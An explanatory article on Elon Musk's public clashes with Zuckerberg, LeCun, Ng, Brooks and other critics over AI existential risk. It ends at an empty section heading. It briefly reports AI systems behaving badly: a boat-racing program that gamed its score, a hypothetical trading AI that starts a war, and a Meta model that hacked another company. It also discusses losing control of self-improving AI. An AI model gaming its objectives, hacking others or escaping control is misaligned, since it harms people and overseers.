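# Elon Musk's public clashes with AI researchers and tech leaders over AI danger

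## What Musk warned of and who disputed him

Elon Musk, who runs the electric-car maker Tesla and the rocket company SpaceX, has warned publicly since 2014 that advanced artificial intelligence could destroy civilization. Some AI researchers and technology executives have publicly replied that he is wrong, that he does not understand the field, or that his warnings do harm.

Musk also builds the technology he warns about. He co-founded the AI lab OpenAI in 2015, broke with it in 2018 and started a competitor, xAI, in 2023. By May 2026 xAI was part of SpaceX, according to Fortune (2026). Several people who dispute him run or work for rival companies, so both sides have had money at stake for much of the argument.

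### Terms

Five terms recur in the dispute, and the parties do not always use them alike.

- An existential risk is a risk of human extinction or of a permanent, drastic loss of humanity's prospects. An asteroid large enough to kill everyone would pose one. A plane crash does not, however terrible it is for the people aboard.
- Narrow AI is a system for one kind of task, such as driving or playing Go. AlphaGo, the program with which Google's DeepMind laboratory beat the Go champion Lee Sedol in 2016, could not have played a hand of poker.
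- Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI able to do most intellectual work that people can do. A single system that kept a company's accounts and could then learn to draft its contracts would be a step toward it. Some critics reject the concept. Jerome Pesenti, then head of AI at Facebook, dismissed it in 2020 as "meaningless" in a post that The Next Web reproduced. Rejecting the word is not the same as rejecting the goal, though: Yann LeCun had set up Facebook's own research laboratory with the explicit aim of creating human-like intelligence, as Fortune (2020) reported.
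- Superintelligence is AI far more capable than the best humans in nearly every field, for instance a system that outdid the best physicists at physics and the best generals at strategy.
- AI safety is the research and advocacy aimed at preventing serious harm from advanced AI, including loss of human control. One small example of its subject matter comes from Metz (2018), in *Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk and the Feud Over Killer Robots*. OpenAI trained a system to score points in a boat-racing video game, and the system scored them by spinning in circles and ramming other boats. Safety researchers want to know how to stop a far more capable system from meeting its instructions in a way that nobody wanted.

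### Where the worry came from

Musk took the idea that AI could endanger humanity from an AI developer, Demis Hassabis, a co-founder of DeepMind. *Inside Elon Musk's Struggle for the Future of AI* (Isaacson, 2023), an extract from Isaacson's biography of Musk, gives the fullest account. The two met at a conference in 2012, and Hassabis then visited Musk at the SpaceX factory. Musk explained that a colony on Mars might preserve human consciousness if a world war, an asteroid or a general collapse ended civilization on Earth. Hassabis told him to add AI to the list, because machines could surpass people and perhaps decide to dispose of them. Musk was silent for almost a minute. He then invested $5 million in DeepMind to monitor what it was doing.

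In a more pointed version from The New York Times, which Gizmodo Australia repeats, Hassabis said the Mars plan would work so long as superintelligent machines did not follow people there and destroy humanity on Mars too. The accounts differ in wording and both were published years after the event, so his exact words are uncertain. In both, the idea was new to Musk and left him silent. It also challenged his reason for building rockets, since intelligent machines might still reach a colony distant enough to be safe from a war on Earth.

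A few weeks later Musk described DeepMind to his friend Larry Page, the co-founder of Google, and the two began to argue. According to Isaacson, their worst argument was at Musk's birthday party in 2013. Musk said that without safeguards, AI systems might make humans irrelevant or extinct. Page asked why that would matter, since machines that surpassed people would be the next stage of evolution, and he called Musk a "specist", someone biased in favor of their own species. Google bought DeepMind in January 2014, after Musk tried and failed to arrange financing to stop the deal. Musk told this story under oath in April 2026, at the trial of his lawsuit against OpenAI, and said OpenAI was created essentially because of that discussion with Page, as The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reported.

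Musk's concern about AI came partly from books. In the summer of 2014 he read *Superintelligence*, in which the Oxford philosopher Nick Bostrom asks whether machines smarter than people would save or destroy humanity. He also recommended James Barrat's *Our Final Invention*, according to The Christian Science Monitor's *Will the machines take over*.

### The statements of 2014

Musk put the worry to a wide public in a tweet on the night of August 2–3, 2014. After recommending Bostrom's book he wrote: "We need to be super careful with AI. Potentially more dangerous than nukes." Pasick (2014), in *Elon Musk Says Robots Could Be More Dangerous Than Nukes*, reprinted it beside a second tweet, in which Musk hoped that humans were not just the "biological boot loader" for digital superintelligence and added that this was increasingly probable. (A boot loader is the small program that starts a computer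 and then hands over to the main system.)

Musk's best-known warning followed on October 24, at a symposium of MIT's aeronautics department, when an audience member asked whether he planned to enter the field of AI. The Daily Dot's *Elon Musk compares artificial intelligence research to 'summoning the demon'* includes a transcript of the exchange. Musk said that if he had to guess at the biggest existential threat, it was probably AI, and that he was increasingly inclined to think there should be some regulatory oversight, perhaps national and international. He then said, "With artificial intelligence we're summoning the demon." In the stories, he added, the man with the pentagram and the holy water is sure he can control the demon, and it doesn't work out.

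Musk's comparison of AI to a demon was repeated more widely than the qualifications he attached to it. Kedmey (2014), in *Elon Musk warns artificial intelligence is like 'summoning the demon'*, wrote that Musk had given his warning "in no uncertain terms", although Musk had said "if I had to guess" and "probably". Ford (2018), in *Architects of Intelligence*, a book of interviews with AI researchers, cited the demon comparison as a case of "especially extreme rhetoric" and observed that none of the very prominent public figures who had issued such warnings was an actual AI expert. This is true of Musk, but it leaves out where he got the idea.

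### The argument to the governors

Musk made his fullest public case about the danger of AI on July 15, 2017, at a meeting in Rhode Island of the National Governors Association, a bipartisan body of US state governors. Brian Sandoval, the governor of Nevada, asked him whether robots would take everybody's jobs. Musk said that robots would do everything better than people, and that losing jobs was not the worst danger. "AI is a fundamental risk to the existence of human civilization," he said, according to the transcript from e-Discovery Team's *Elon Musk Governor's Interview*. Combined with his other statements, his argument has four premises.

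1. Machines may come to outthink people at nearly everything. Musk told Isaacson that human intelligence was leveling off while computer intelligence grew exponentially, and that new systems could teach themselves and even upgrade their own code.
2. Machines that outthink people could act against them, and people might then be unable to stop them. This is the point of the demon story, in which the man who summons the demon is sincere, well prepared and mistaken.
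3. Regulation normally arrives after the damage. In Musk's description to the governors, bad things happen, the public protests, companies resist, and many years later a government sets up an agency.
4. With AI that would be too late. Car accidents, airplane crashes, faulty drugs and bad food harmed certain groups of people, and society as a whole survived to write the rules. A disaster that ended civilization would leave nobody to learn from it.

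Musk concluded that governments should begin to oversee AI before anything goes wrong. He argued that a company that slows down alone expects a competitor to crush it, and its shareholders will ask why it is not moving faster. Only a regulator, in his view, can make every company pause at the same time until the regulator is satisfied that continuing is safe. Musk presented himself as a reluctant supporter of regulation, a businessman who finds it "irksome" but would not want to fly without an aviation authority.

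None of the four premises requires that superintelligence be near or that catastrophe be likely. Someone who put the chance of catastrophe at one in a hundred could accept all four and still want oversight, because premise 4 concerns what happens if the bad outcome comes, however improbable. This is the argument's main strength, and a critic who replies only that the danger is decades away has not refuted it. The weak point is the step from the premises to the conclusion. Early rules help only if regulators know what to regulate, and their drawbacks might outweigh a sufficiently small or distant risk. Some of the governors raised the first problem immediately. Musk answered that government should start by gaining "insight" into the state of research, according to KQED's *Elon Musk Warns Governors*.

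He also claimed much more than the premises support. He told the governors that people would be "extremely afraid" once they understood the situation, and that they should be. That is a claim about how likely and how close the danger is, and he offered little support for it beyond his own access to cutting-edge AI, which his listeners could not check. Much of the criticism that followed was directed at this stronger claim.

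Musk has changed his remedies for AI danger more than his reasons for fearing it. He gave money to safety research, co-founded OpenAI so that Google would not dominate the field, and in March 2023 signed the pause letter, which asked for a six-month halt to training the most powerful models. The next month, by Isaacson's account, he was setting goals for the engineers at xAI. In court in April 2026 he compared a machine much smarter than humans to a "very smart child", which parents cannot control once it grows up but can raise to be honest and good. By July he had told The Economist that he was still worried but had become optimistic, since "all roads lead to acceleration of AI" (quoted in The News International, *Musk says 'enjoy the ride' on AI, hours before control crisis*, 2026). By then Musk and other technology leaders had partly swapped the positions of 2014. Royle (2026), in *Google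 DeepMind chief AI officer warns the odds of AI wiping out*, contrasted Musk's utopian vision with the warnings of other technology leaders, including executives at OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind who had signed a 2023 statement on the risk of extinction.

### The people who disputed him

Musk's opponents disagreed with him for different reasons. Page accepted that machines might replace people and did not see that as a loss. Most of the academic critics thought superintelligence was too far off to plan for. Several people at the leading laboratories shared Musk's fear but objected to how he acted on it.

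- Mark Zuckerberg, founder and chief executive of Facebook (now Meta), is an executive and not a researcher. He invited Musk to dinner in 2014 to talk him out of his fears, and in July 2017 he called such warnings "pretty irresponsible", to which Musk replied that Zuckerberg's understanding was "limited", as Samuelson (2017), in *Elon Musk Just Dissed Mark Zuckerberg's Understanding of Artificial Intelligence*, reported.
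- Yann LeCun is a pioneer of deep learning, the technique of training many-layered neural networks that underlies today's AI. He led Facebook's laboratory from 2013 and was Meta's chief AI scientist when he mocked xAI and its owner in a post of May 2024 that Gizmodo (2024) reprinted. He has since left to start a company, AMI Labs, and has "zero concerns" about human extinction, according to Forlini (2026), in *AI 'godfather' Yann LeCun has 'zero concerns' about human extinction*. He was raising $1 billion for his own venture when he called xAI a "failure", as Constantin (2026), in *Yann LeCun calls xAI a 'failure', warns of AI bubble*, noted.
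- Jerome Pesenti ran both research and applied AI at Facebook when he wrote in May 2020 that Musk "has no idea what he is talking about" on the subject. Musk's reply was two words long, and Rogers (2020), in *'Facebook sucks'*, used it as a headline.
- Andrew Ng, a Stanford computer scientist, co-founded the Google Brain research team and was chief scientist of the Chinese search company Baidu from 2014 to 2017.
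- Subbarao Kambhampati, of Arizona State University, was president of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, the field's main scholarly society, when Musk addressed the governors. He objected to the speech, as did Pedro Domingos of the University of Washington and two Google researchers, François Chollet and David Ha. Inverse's *A.I. Scientists to Elon Musk* collected their replies.
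- Oren Etzioni headed the Allen Institute for Artificial Intelligence in Seattle, and Rodney Brooks was a roboticist at MIT. Both argued in public against the fear of superintelligence in 2018.
- Demis Hassabis, who had given Musk the idea, ran DeepMind inside Google. Metz found him in 2018 still regarding Musk's views as extreme, and Zuckerberg's as well.
- Sam Altman co-founded OpenAI with Musk and runs it. He thought Musk's concern sincere and his grasp of the safety problem shallow, by Isaacson's account. Musk later sued him and the company over its move away from its nonprofit origins, and a jury rejected the suit in May 2026, as Tabios (2026), in *Jury rejects Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI and Sam Altman*, reported.
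- Joshua Achiam was a young researcher at OpenAI in 2018 when he told Musk to his face that his plan to hurry toward AGI was reckless. Musk called him a jackass, according to Achiam's testimony at the trial, which The American Bazaar (2026) reported.
- Dario Amodei, then a colleague of Achiam's, now heads Anthropic, the maker of the Claude models. In November 2026 Musk mocked the company's fear of superintelligence just as it was agreeing to pay SpaceX $1.25 billion a month for computing, according to IBTimes UK's *Elon Musk Mocks Anthropic With Chilling AI Warning* (2026).

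### The clashes by date

| Date | Event | Source |
|---|---|---|
| Aug 2–3, 2014 | Musk tweets that AI is potentially more dangerous than nuclear weapons | Pasick |
| Oct 24, 2014 | Musk compares AI development at MIT to summoning a demon | Kedmey |
| Nov 19, 2014 | Zuckerberg, LeCun and others try to change Musk's mind over dinner | Metz |
| Jul 15, 2017 | Musk asks US governors for early regulation of AI | e-Discovery Team |
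| Jul 2017 | Kambhampati, Domingos, Chollet and Ha dispute the speech | Inverse |
| Jul 23, 2017 | Zuckerberg calls AI doomsday warnings "pretty irresponsible" | Samuelson |
| Jul 25, 2017 | Musk calls Zuckerberg's understanding of AI "limited" | Samuelson |
| Feb 2018 | Musk calls Achiam a jackass at an OpenAI staff meeting | The American Bazaar |
| May 13, 2020 | Pesenti criticizes Musk's knowledge of AI and his choice of risks | The Next Web |
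| May 14, 2020 | Musk replies "Facebook sucks" | Rogers |
| Mar 2023 | Musk signs the pause letter | The letter itself |
| May 27, 2024 | LeCun mocks Musk's claims about AI in reply to an xAI job posting | Gizmodo |
| Apr 28, 2026 | Musk testifies against OpenAI and restates his fear of uncontrollable AI | The Philadelphia Inquirer |
| May 2026 | A jury rejects Musk's suit against OpenAI and Altman | Tabios |
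| Jun 2026 | LeCun calls xAI a "failure" | Constantin |
| Nov 2026 | Musk mocks Anthropic's fear of superintelligence | IBTimes UK |

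## Mark Zuckerberg and the charge of irresponsibility

Mark Zuckerberg first tried to change Musk's mind in private, over dinner at his home in Palo Alto on November 19, 2014, less than four weeks after Musk's demon remark at MIT. Two leading researchers from Facebook's new AI laboratory and two other Facebook executives joined in trying to persuade him. Yann LeCun, who was there, recalled Musk saying, "I genuinely believe this is dangerous." Metz, who first reported the dinner in 2018, could not get Musk or Zuckerberg to discuss it in detail, so the Facebook side's arguments are not on record.

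A few weeks later Musk phoned LeCun and asked for the names of top AI researchers who could work on Tesla's self-driving car. The request was consistent with his warnings, because he feared machines that outthink people at nearly everything, and a self-driving car is narrow AI. Zuckerberg would later accuse the alarmists of opposing self-driving cars, the same kind of product Musk was recruiting for.

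### The exchange of July 2017

On Sunday, July 23, 2017, eight days after Musk's speech to the governors, Zuckerberg took questions on Facebook Live while smoking meat in his backyard. One viewer mentioned an interview in which Musk had called AI his largest fear for the future, and asked for Zuckerberg's thoughts. The World Economic Forum's *Mark Zuckerberg and Elon Musk have argued about the future of AI* (2017) quotes his answer at length. Without naming Musk, Zuckerberg said that he was optimistic about AI in particular and did not understand people who "drum up these doomsday scenarios". He called such talk negative and "pretty irresponsible". He said AI would make cars safer and was already helping to diagnose diseases, so he had trouble seeing why anyone would want to slow it down. Fox News also quoted him as saying that he did not see how "in good conscience some people can do that",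 by which he meant arguing against AI and therefore against these benefits.

Musk replied early on Tuesday, July 25, after a Twitter user tagged him in a post about the broadcast. "I've talked to Mark about this," he wrote. "His understanding of the subject is limited." When a mechanical engineer asked him to back up his concerns in a blog post, Musk answered, "Movie on the subject coming soon...", according to IBTimes UK's *Billionaire bun fight*.

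That evening Zuckerberg posted his congratulations to Facebook's AI researchers on a paper that had won an award at a computer vision conference. He explained his optimism again, and again did not mention Musk. In *Mark Zuckerberg Argues Against Elon Musk's View of Artificial Intelligence… Again*, Vanian (2017) took the mention of the prize as a reply to the word "limited", which the timing makes likely. If so, the reply was beside the point, because a computer vision prize shows that Facebook employed good researchers but has no bearing on whether people could control a superintelligence.

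### Does alarm cost lives?

Zuckerberg's broadcast and his follow-up post together contain a better argument than either does alone. It has four steps.

1. AI will save lives. Cars that drive themselves will crash less often than human drivers do, and software will help doctors to diagnose illness and choose the right drugs.
2. Those benefits depend on progress in shared methods. "Every time we improve our AI methods, all of these systems get better," Zuckerberg wrote in the follow-up, which City A.M.'s *Mark Zuckerberg and Elon Musk are embroiled in a geeky spat* reprinted.
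3. People who spread doomsday scenarios slow that progress, or want to.
4. Delay costs lives, so spreading the scenarios is irresponsible.

Zuckerberg's argument is about the effects of a warning and leaves open whether the warning is true. He did not say that superintelligence was impossible or harmless. Keiran Harris, an Australian writer, addressed this a week after the broadcast in Quillette's *Elon Musk, Mark Zuckerberg, and the Importance of Taking AI Risks Seriously* (2017). Harris wrote that AI might turn out to be the best invention in history and still pose an existential risk. He added that Musk, as the founder of Tesla, presumably knew about the benefits of automated vehicles.

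Musk also accepted that autonomous driving could save lives. Metz reported that on a Tesla earnings call in 2018, Musk scolded journalists for not focusing on the deaths it could prevent. His complaint was close to Zuckerberg's complaint about him, except that Musk was casting reporters as the alarmists. Both men were probably too confident about the timing. Zuckerberg spoke of cars "that aren't going to have accidents", while Tesla's driving system was in use during two fatal crashes, in May 2016 and March 2018.

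A rule prompted by Musk's warnings about superintelligence could also have delayed safer cars, depending on how broad it was. A rule aimed only at superintelligence would not have affected a braking system or a program that reads X-rays. But the neural networks that helped cars recognize pedestrians belonged to the same family of methods that many researchers, including the leaders of DeepMind and OpenAI, saw as a path to superintelligence. A rule broad enough to restrain the whole family would have delayed the cars too. Musk had told the governors that a regulator should be able to make every company pause, but he had not said what work they would have to stop, so Zuckerberg had some reason to worry. He would have had much less reason to worry, on behalf of drivers and patients, about a rule confined to the most powerful models, which is what the pause letter proposed in 2023.

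Zuckerberg offered no evidence for step 3, and he named no car or diagnostic tool that fear of superintelligence had delayed. Musk's career suggests that alarm can instead speed up AI development, since his fear of Google's lead was a reason for founding OpenAI. In March 2023 he told Tesla investors, speaking of AI, "I fear I may have done some things to accelerate it" (Mollman, 2023, *Elon Musk says A.I. is 'quite dangerous technology'*). In July 2017 it was reasonable to predict that a frightened public might push lawmakers into clumsy rules, but Zuckerberg spoke as if the harm were already under way.

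Zuckerberg also treated warning of disaster, asking for a slower pace and "arguing against AI" as the same thing. Musk had warned of disaster and had asked for a regulator that could impose a slower pace, but he had not argued against AI. Medicine, one of Zuckerberg's own examples, shows the difference. Drug agencies make companies run trials before they sell a drug, and some patients die while waiting for drugs that turn out to work. People who support trials do so because they think the trials prevent more harm than the waiting causes, not because they oppose medicine.

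The same comparison applies to AI. As a rough calculation, suppose that AI in cars and clinics would save a million lives a year, and that regulation would delay it by one year. About 7.5 billion people were alive in 2017. Counting only them, the delay would save more lives on average than it lost if it cut the chance of human extinction by more than one in 7,500. That is a low bar for anyone who takes the danger at all seriously. To show that caution would lose more lives than it saved, Zuckerberg needed to argue either that the danger was smaller than that or that early regulation would not reduce it, but he did neither. The second would have been easier to argue, because a regulator set up in 2017 would have had little idea what to regulate.

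The calculation is also open to doubt because, when every human life is at stake, almost any sacrifice seems justified for a tiny and unproven reduction in risk. Opponents of many other technologies could use the same reasoning. The calculation does not show that Musk was right to ask for regulation, but it does show that a list of AI's benefits, however long, could not prove him wrong.

Zuckerberg's follow-up post listed medical diagnosis and safer cars among AI's benefits, but also better content in Facebook's News Feed and more relevant search results. AFP's *Musk, Zuckerberg duel over artificial intelligence* (2017) noted that Facebook was among Silicon Valley's largest investors in AI. A general slowdown would have hurt the company's business, regardless of any effect on patients.

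### What Musk did not explain

Musk offered no argument in his reply and did not say what Zuckerberg had misunderstood. When the engineer gave him a chance to explain, he mentioned a film.

Musk may have meant that Zuckerberg had overlooked one kind of danger. Zuckerberg had cautioned in his answer that technology can serve good or bad ends, so people need to be careful about what they build, how they build it and how others will use it. That covers misuse and careless engineering, but Musk was also worried about a system that does what its owner asked, with results the owner never wanted. In a Werner Herzog documentary that Vanian quoted, he gave the example of a hedge fund that tells its AI only to maximize the value of a portfolio. Without anyone at the fund misusing it, the AI could decide that the best method was to bet against consumer stocks, buy defense stocks and start a war. Harris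 similarly argued that people who swat a mosquito at dinner don't hate it but just don't care about it, and that a superintelligence might regard people the same way.

If that was the gap Musk saw, his criticism of the Facebook Live answer was fair, although a few remarks made over a barbecue are a poor test of what someone understands. But ignorance cannot explain the whole disagreement. LeCun, who had helped invent the methods in question and had argued with Musk over dinner, publicly took Zuckerberg's side that week, and Musk could not plausibly have called LeCun's understanding of neural networks limited.

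### Hassabis, Gates and a concession to Congress

Demis Hassabis, who thought Musk's and Zuckerberg's views were both extreme, told Metz in 2018 that the threat had not yet arrived, but that Facebook's recent troubles were a warning and people should use the intervening years to prepare for "when things get serious in the decades to come". He agreed with Zuckerberg that there was no emergency, but also with Musk that it would be a mistake to wait for one. Neither billionaire had given much weight to both points. Musk told the governors that people ought to be extremely afraid, and Zuckerberg responded to that fear without discussing how to prepare.

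In April 2018, Congress questioned Zuckerberg for two days about data privacy and the spread of misinformation on Facebook. He proposed AI as part of the remedy, but conceded that many of Facebook's AI systems "make decisions in ways that people don't really understand", and called this a central question for the next decade and beyond. He was talking about existing products, so the remark does not show that he feared superintelligence. But it weakens his answer from the previous summer, which relied on builders being careful. Engineers can test a system whose decisions they cannot explain, but they will have trouble predicting what it will do in a situation they did not test.

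Microsoft co-founder Bill Gates seemed to contradict Musk even more flatly. In a Financial Times podcast released on March 1, 2023, an interviewer asked him whether "strong A.I." worried him. "It's fine, there's no threat," Gates said. On the same day, Musk told Tesla's investors that AI was "quite dangerous technology" and needed some kind of regulatory authority. Mollman set the two remarks side by side, but Gates is not firmly an optimist about AI. Five years earlier, Metz had named him among the influential people concerned about machines more intelligent than humans. In the podcast, Gates went on to talk about users who provoke chatbots into strange answers, a fault of current products that is far from a risk of extinction. Microsoft had put $1 billion into OpenAI in 2019 and had just announced that it would invest billions more.

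### Meta sets out to build superintelligence

In 2025 Zuckerberg made superintelligence his company's goal. On June 30 he gathered Meta's AI teams into a new organization, Meta Superintelligence Labs, and appointed Alexandr Wang, who had run the data-labeling company Scale AI, as Meta's first chief AI officer. He told employees in a memo that Fortune (2025) obtained that superintelligence was "coming into sight".

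A month later he explained the plan to the public in a letter, Meta's *Personal Superintelligence*. He wrote that Meta had begun to see glimpses of its AI systems improving themselves, slowly but undeniably, and that he wanted to give everyone a superintelligence of their own. He added that superintelligence "will raise novel safety concerns", though he did not say what they were. Meta would have to be rigorous about reducing the risks and careful about which models it made open source (free for anyone to download and modify). This was a change from 2017, when he had dismissed talk of such dangers as something naysayers drummed up.

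On August 10, 2026, Zuckerberg published a 6,500-word letter, Meta's *The Future is for Everyone*. One part addresses existential risk by name, and another discusses keeping control of superintelligence. Some of the letter resembles what he said in the backyard broadcast. He wrote that he was surprised to find AI developers' talk "so filled with doom", and that he did not understand why people who believed AI would end most jobs and much of humanity's relevance would rush to build it. A version of that question also applied to Musk, who had warned about AI for years before founding xAI.

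The case for safety in this letter is new. Zuckerberg argued that people's values conflict, so no single superintelligence could be good to everyone, however well its makers designed it. Safety had to come from a balance of power, with billions of people directing agents that pursue their owners' goals and keep one another in check. He gave the example of a superintelligent lawyer. If one person had such a lawyer, that person would win cases they deserved to lose, but if everybody had one, the courts would be fairer than they are today. People will not hand sensitive tasks to agents they distrust, he continued. So once billions of people are using and scrutinizing such agents, "we will have solved alignment to individuals' interests". (Alignment means getting an AI system to pursue the goals that people intend.)

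That last inference is doubtful. Users cannot tell from a correct grocery order how an agent would behave with far greater abilities or in new circumstances. Facebook had a vast number of users before Zuckerberg had to explain to Congress what had gone wrong with it, so its popularity had not been good evidence of its safety.

Zuckerberg himself raised a harder problem, recursive self-improvement, in which an AI system makes itself more capable and then uses the new capability to improve itself again. He wrote that such a system could in theory get at least 100 times as much intelligence from each gigawatt of power, and so outweigh everyone else combined while running on a fraction of the world's computers. As a remedy, he proposed that Meta, other leading laboratories and cloud companies commit the "significant majority" of their computing to people's own goals.

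Zuckerberg's own figure shows that holding a majority of the world's computing power might guarantee little. If a self-improving system runs on 10% of that power and becomes 100 times as efficient, it has the equivalent of 1,000% of the original total, about 11 times what the other 90% can provide. The majority share would preserve a balance only if the laboratories quickly gave the same gains to everyone's agents, or if several rival systems reached that point together. Zuckerberg counted on the rival systems, but he also wanted laboratories to watch self-improving systems closely and to "coordinate and adjust" at any sign of harmful behavior, which assumes that the signs would appear in time.

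The letter contains one concrete limit on Zuckerberg's authority. Meta's independent directors would approve the safety criteria for releasing models and review whether each release met them. How much this restrains him is unclear, since he controls the company and could presumably replace directors who disagreed with him. His position on speed had barely changed since 2017, when he defended faster progress for the sake of patients and drivers. He now added national rivalry as a reason, warning that any policy that slowed American releases "even by a month" could endanger the country's lead.

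Chan and Ortutay (2026) reported in *Mark Zuckerberg writes 6,500-word essay calling concentration the biggest AI risk* that the letter came out days after one of Meta's models had hacked another company. Anthony Aguirre, head of the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on AI risk, asked what made Meta think that it or anyone could control something "exponentially smarter, faster, and more capable". Musk gave the institute $10 million in 2015.

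In September 2026 Musk and Zuckerberg disagreed again, this time over a proposal by Dario Amodei of Anthropic. Amodei wanted companies and countries to coordinate a slowdown, and laboratories to give outside evaluators the kind of access their employees have. Sam Altman and Musk supported the proposal, according to ABC News' *Zuckerberg distances Meta from calls for a coordinated approach* (2026), though two months earlier Musk had said that all roads led to acceleration. Zuckerberg objected, writing on September 15 that each laboratory had both the responsibility and the incentive to train its models at a safe pace. He argued that companies faced "significant liability" for harm and that customers would not want agents that failed to do what they asked (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026, *Mark Zuckerberg says AI doesn't need an industry-wide slowdown*). Meta had held back its own agent, Muse, for several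 months to make it safe, without calling on other companies to wait.

The Muse delay shows that a company can slow down alone, which counts against Musk's claim that only a regulator can make this happen. But the delay concerned a product that customers would judge for themselves, and a company hacked by an AI model may not be a customer of the firm that built the model. The hacked company can sue, so liability helps in that case, but after a catastrophe on the scale Musk feared, there might be no one left to sue. Zuckerberg had also undercut his own position in August, when he wrote that any laboratory that kept its AI from directing substantial computing power toward improving itself would "inherently fall behind". Musk had made much the same argument to the governors in 2017, when he explained why companies would not slow down unless someone forced them all to.

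Two months later, on November 22, 2026, an Anthropic employee posted a proof of the Riemann hypothesis that he had guided Claude through. Wang, Meta's AI chief, then wrote that it was hard to imagine humanity keeping control over "fully unconstrained recursive self-improvement", or over a superintelligence 1,000 times smarter than people in every field. Giella (2026), in *Meta AI chief makes dire warning over impact of superintelligence on humans*, also reported that Wang defended Zuckerberg, who had urged every laboratory to devote most of its computing to serving people. Wang denied that superintelligence was inevitable and said the industry needed to leave its default path. On the same day, Musk was promoting SpaceX's plans to use "a lot of SI", short for superintelligence.

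## Andrew Ng and other researchers: too early to worry, and a distraction

Zuckerberg objected that Musk's warnings might harm useful products. AI researchers more often argued that superintelligence was too far off to work on, that talk of it drew attention away from harm AI was already doing, or that Musk did not know the field. Critics tended to combine these arguments, sometimes in a single tweet, but each needs different evidence, and a person can accept one and reject the others.

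### Overpopulation on Mars

In Splinter's 2015 interview *The case against killer robots*, Andrew Ng, then chief scientist at Baidu, said he did not work on preventing AI from turning evil for the same reason that he did not work on "combating overpopulation on the planet Mars". In a few hundred years, he said, people may have colonized Mars, and colonists may be dying in a crowded, polluted colony. Someone could then ask why nobody had cared. Ng's answer was that nobody could do anything productive about the problem yet.

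Ng had a technical reason for thinking human-level AI was far off. Translation systems of the time had processed nearly all the text available in both English and Chinese, far more than anyone could read in a lifetime, yet they translated much worse than people who had seen a fraction of it. Ng concluded that humans learn very differently, and that matching them would take "significantly different algorithms and ideas". He said AI might turn evil in hundreds or thousands of years, but he did not know which.

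The Mars comparison implies both that people who start much later will still finish before the danger arrives and that any work done now would be wasted, since nobody knows what the dangerous machines will be like. In *Andrew Ng dismisses UFAI concerns* (UFAI means "unfriendly AI"), a forum discussion of the interview, one participant pointed out that Ng's real objection was that he saw no fruitful problem to work on. That could be true even if the danger were near.

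In the same discussion, a participant credited the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit that studies how to control advanced AI, with a reply to the claim about time. The reply was that people shouldn't be confident of having enough time if nobody knows when superintelligence will come. For example, safeguards might take thirty years to develop, and a forecaster might expect superintelligence in about a century but see a one-in-ten chance of it within thirty years. Work that started today would then have a one-in-ten chance of finishing too late, and each year of delay would raise that chance.

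Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at the University of California, Berkeley, responded to Ng's Mars comparison in an October 2019 article, *Many Experts Say We Shouldn’t Worry About Superintelligent AI. They’re Wrong*. He argued that when to start worrying depends on how long a solution will take as well as on when the problem will arrive. If astronomers found a large asteroid on course to hit Earth in 2069, he wrote, nobody would wait until 2068 to start work. He also thought the comparison was misleading, because nobody is trying to move billions of people to Mars, while companies and governments are spending heavily to make AI more capable. He suggested comparing AI development instead to a plan to move the human race to Mars without considering what people would breathe, drink or eat there.

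Russell's asteroid analogy makes his case look stronger than it was, because the astronomers in it know what is coming and when. In 2019, nobody knew either about superintelligence. His analogy of migrating to Mars is a better reply because it doesn't depend on a date. Anyone building the rocket should already be asking how people will breathe when they arrive.

Russell argued separately that useful work was possible, which neither picture shows. Engineers normally build AI to pursue a fixed objective that people specify, but people cannot write down everything they care about. Researchers can start looking for a replacement for that design using existing systems. OpenAI's boat-racing program was a small example of the problem. This reduces Ng's objection to a doubt about whether solutions that work on boat races will carry over to a superintelligence, which researchers cannot settle without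 building something much closer to one.

Toby Walsh of the University of New South Wales also thought it was too early to worry, and called Musk alarmist in Discover's *Artificial Intelligence Experts Respond to Elon Musk's Dire Warning for U.S. Governors*. He had surveyed 300 leading AI researchers, most of whom expected machines as smart as humans to take at least 50 more years, a forecast that now looks too long. He was not too worried about what would follow, because a "healthy research community" was working on safeguards and would probably have them ready. This reason conflicts with Ng's position, since that community would not have existed if everyone had shared Ng's view of what was worth working on.

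### The replies to the governors' speech

Many researchers, including Walsh, responded within days to Musk's July 2017 speech to the US governors. Pedro Domingos tweeted only the word "sigh". Subbarao Kambhampati, then president of the field's main scholarly society, told Inverse that Musk's takeover scenarios were "rather far-fetched". He said that he could not object to a small set of people thinking about them, but Musk's "megaphone" bothered him because he thought it was distorting the public debate.

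François Chollet of Google wrote that AI and machine learning make "a few existing threats worse" and that it was unclear whether they create any new ones. Propaganda, surveillance and war are all older than computers, so his description covers many of the dangers of AI. It holds only as long as AI remains a tool that someone controls. Oren Etzioni said outright in his reply to Musk that AI is a tool, and Fei-Fei Li, who directed Stanford's AI laboratory, similarly told Discover that machines have no values except human ones. But in Musk's example of a hedge fund whose AI starts a war to raise the value of its portfolio, the AI pursues only a human value, the wish for money, and causes a disaster because its owner left out everything else that people value.

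Rodney Brooks replied at a robotics event at MIT on July 17, two days after the speech. "Let's talk about regulation of the self-driving system on his Teslas," he said, according to Axios' *Robotics experts dismiss Musk's call for AI regulation*. Tye Brady, chief technologist at Amazon Robotics, told the same audience that people would always be in charge of their technology, though Axios reported no argument for this.

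Brooks's joke at Musk's expense also made a serious point. Musk had told the governors that regulators usually act only after people have been hurt, and he wanted them to act sooner this time. A driver had already died in May 2016 while using Tesla's system. Rules for that system would have tested Musk's commitment to regulation because they would have cost his own company something, while rules for superintelligence would have cost Tesla little in 2017. Brooks's remark does not address whether superintelligence is dangerous, and a government can regulate cars while also preparing for worse dangers.

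The critics agreed that Musk had picked the wrong danger, but they disagreed about what governments should do instead.

| Critic | What to worry about first | What to do about it | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Etzioni | Jobs and weapons | Inform the public; create no new regulator | Discover |
| Walsh | Biased algorithms, autonomous weapons, privacy, distorted political debate | Regulate today's "stupid AI" now | Discover |
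| Martin Ford | Lost jobs, privacy, cybercrime, military robots | Avoid immediate limits, because of competition with China | Discover |
| Kambhampati | Realistic short-term effects on society | Discuss them openly | Inverse |
| Brooks | Self-driving cars already on sale | Start with rules for Tesla's system | Axios |

Walsh therefore agreed with Musk that government should start regulating AI immediately, while Etzioni said that AI needs regulation "like the Pacific ocean needs global warming". But Etzioni wanted research on "AI guardians", systems that would watch other AI systems and help ensure they obey human laws and values. This is AI safety research, though he offered it as an alternative to Musk's concerns.

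### The distraction argument

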